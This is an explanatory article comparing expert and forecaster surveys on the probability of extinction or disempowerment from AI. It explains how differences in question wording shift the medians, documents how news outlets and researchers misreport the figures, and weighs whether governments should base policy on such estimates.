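Grace and colleagues describe their results as broadly in line with earlier expert surveys, but add that those surveys differ substantially from each other. When earlier surveys vary that much, a new result can easily be broadly in line with them. The table compares the AI Impacts medians with several others, including four from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included 88 superforecasters, 15 general experts on existential risk, and 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats.

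| Who answered | Condition | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: 2,704 researchers | HLMI will exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Long run | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019: 524 researchers | Human-level AI, by a lower standard | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Long run | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: 1,321 researchers | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
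| AI Impacts, 2023: 655 researchers | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022: AI experts | None | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022: nuclear and biological experts | None | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament, 2022: existential-risk experts | None | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | None | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
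| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard book-talk audience, March 2026 | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 40–60% |

The medians from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel don't fit in this table, because each applies to one particular rate of AI progress.

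Differences in wording could explain only some of these gaps. If a person's answers are consistent, asking about a narrower outcome or an earlier deadline can lower their estimate but never raise it. Adding a condition can raise or lower it. But people aren't always consistent, as the answers about losing control of AI showed.

The gap between AI Impacts' 5% and the tournament's 3% for AI experts could arise without any disagreement. If Marek expected any catastrophe to come 40 years after HLMI, he would give 5% on the impact question and 3% in the tournament. The tournament also counted only extinction, while the AI Impacts questions include other outcomes. Chance could also explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

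The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%. Wording can't explain this difference, since both groups answered the same question. They disagreed about the danger, or at least about how to put it into numbers. The size of the disagreement is uncertain, because the superforecasters' interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75% and slightly overlaps the experts'. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and AI Impacts' 5% is about thirteenfold. Very roughly, the different questions could account for the drop from 5% to 3%, and the different people for the much larger drop from 3% to 0.38%.

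The 25% from the 59 leaders is harder to break down. The question they answered covered every cause, and one leader attributed most of the risk to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The question also included "permanent human disempowerment" without requiring it to be as severe as extinction. Another leader put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

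This broader wording probably explains part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. None of the 59 answered less than 5%, whereas 42% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If wording alone explained the difference, a large share of ordinary AI researchers would have to see a substantial risk from other causes or from mild disempowerment. More likely, people who consider the danger small rarely become leaders in a field devoted to preventing it.

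Kestin and Soares compare means as well as medians. Before the talk, their Harvard audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who answered the original question. That gap is about threefold, smaller than the roughly tenfold gap between the medians.

Comparisons with individual estimates need the same care. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate for the next decade from the company's head of alignment science. He was considering a narrower outcome and a much shorter period than the survey's respondents, which should make his figure lower than theirs, yet it is at least twice their median. But it is one person's view, and 38% of the survey's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his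 estimate and then restates it as a risk by 2030, which cuts the period from a decade to about four years.

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' broadest extinction question and reported a headline figure of 10%. Each model also had to give a 90% interval, a short explanation and the most likely cause, none of which AI Impacts required. The question was the same, so only these extra tasks or differences between models and people could explain why the figure is twice the researchers' median. The models are a poor independent check because their training text probably includes many articles about the survey.

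Some polls of researchers report the share who hold a view, rather than a probability of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. Neither the 36% nor the 17% should be compared with a median probability of 5%. The same is true of the majority in Sandle's November 2026 report who favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI.

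AI Impacts has announced its 2024 survey round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The announcement gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether the 5% median has changed.

### How reports go wrong

Scientific American described headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on the claim that researchers think there's a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A report of the survey's impact question should mention the assumption that HLMI will exist. The extinction questions are not conditional, but a report of them should mention disempowerment as well as extinction.

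A median of 5% isn't enough to identify the question, because three of the four questions have that median. The mean and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance distinguish the impact question from the extinction questions. The impact question has a mean of 9% and a share of 38%, while every extinction question has a mean above 14% and a share above 40%.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances* says "over 1,500" researchers believe there is a 5% chance that "the future development of superhuman AI will cause human extinction". That count probably comes from the impact question, since 58% of its 2,704 respondents is about 1,570. But those people gave *at least* 5%, and many gave far more. The sentence also treats the AI's arrival as certain, and extinction as the whole outcome when it was only an example.

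"Superhuman AI" is a poor substitute for HLMI too. HLMI may be only slightly better than people, but most readers will take "superhuman" to mean far beyond human ability. DailyAI uses the same phrase with an opening quotation mark, so journalists may have copied it from the survey team's early publicity.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* combines two extinction questions. It reports a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median for the question about losing control was 10%. IFLScience calls the 5% a "mean prediction", but it is a median, and the means for the extinction questions were about three to four times as high.

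Researchers make similar slips. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, reports a mean of 14.4% for "extinction risk within 100 years". The figure and deadline are right, but respondents were also counting permanent and severe disempowerment. In their journal article, Grace and colleagues write in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave the extinction questions *more than* 10%, and elsewhere describe such answers as *at least* 10%. Only "at least" can be right for the 51%, because the median answer was 10% and no more than half of the answers can be above the median.

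Another mistake is to treat the median probability as a share of researchers. More than half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. "Five per cent of AI researchers expect extinction" would describe about 140 of the 2,778 respondents as convinced and imply that the rest were not worried.

TIME was more careful, reporting that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI leading to human extinction or something about as bad. This wording fits the extinction questions well, and no condition needs to be added. The survey team, AI Impacts, is less precise in its own summary. It combines all four questions in one statement about "advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar", which drops the condition from the impact question and narrows its outcome.

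*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy proposal, shows that the condition takes up little space. It reports the 38% figure as "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks". An accurate sentence about the median would be:

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that the machines' long-run impact on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

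### Should governments use such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a record of comparable extinctions or a tested theory of how AI would cause one. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and there is no way to check whether they are good at judging an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

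Shendruk argues that a number like 10% sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim that has no data behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists anchoring as a known weakness of expert surveys, meaning that people's answers stay too close to the first number they had in mind.

Grace accepts part of this criticism. In the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, she calls the forecasts rough estimates and says it is often better to do more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. But she gives two reasons to consider the forecasts anyway.

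The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. People have often assumed that none do, which would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true. About 1,030 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who didn't respond thought the danger negligible, those 1,030 would be about one in 18 of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached.

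This argument refutes a claim about what researchers believe, so it doesn't require them to be good forecasters. For the same reason, it can't establish that the danger is real. If researchers' judgment on this subject is as poor as the critics think, their concern is weak evidence about the danger, and confidence would have been no better.

Grace's other reason is that governments can't decide whether to rush or regulate a technology without guessing at its benefits and harms. She would rather they use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guesses of whoever happens to decide. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when most individual predictions are not. But averaging only helps when people's errors cancel out, and it doesn't remove an error that most of them share, such as a tendency to write 5%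 for anything unlikely.

How reliable an estimate a government needs depends on which estimates it has to choose between. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people by 2100. If that risk is 3%, as the AI experts in the tournament estimated, the policy would save 24 million lives on average. If it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the policy would save about 3 million. If it is 1 in 30 million, as members of the public estimated after seeing examples of rare events, the policy would save 27. A government might accept a burdensome policy at either of the first two figures, but not at the third. The case for such a policy therefore depends less on whether the experts or the superforecasters are right than on ruling out the possibility that the risk is minuscule, and critics doubt that anyone's intuition can do that.

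*The AI Risk Spectrum* agrees with Grace, describing even subjective estimates as important inputs for policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the survey to support a global halt to the race towards superintelligence. The survey's estimates assume that HLMI is built, which is useful for this decision because a government that could prevent HLMI needs to know the risk if somebody builds it.

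Converting the answer into an overall risk could mislead a government planning a ban. A researcher might put the risk at 30% if HLMI exists, but give HLMI only a 10% chance of existing because she expects a ban. Her overall risk from HLMI would then be 3%. If the government dropped its plans because of the 3%, it would remove the main reason the figure was so low. The 30% might not be the right figure for its decision either, because HLMI built in defiance of a ban could be more dangerous than HLMI that governments permit and supervise.
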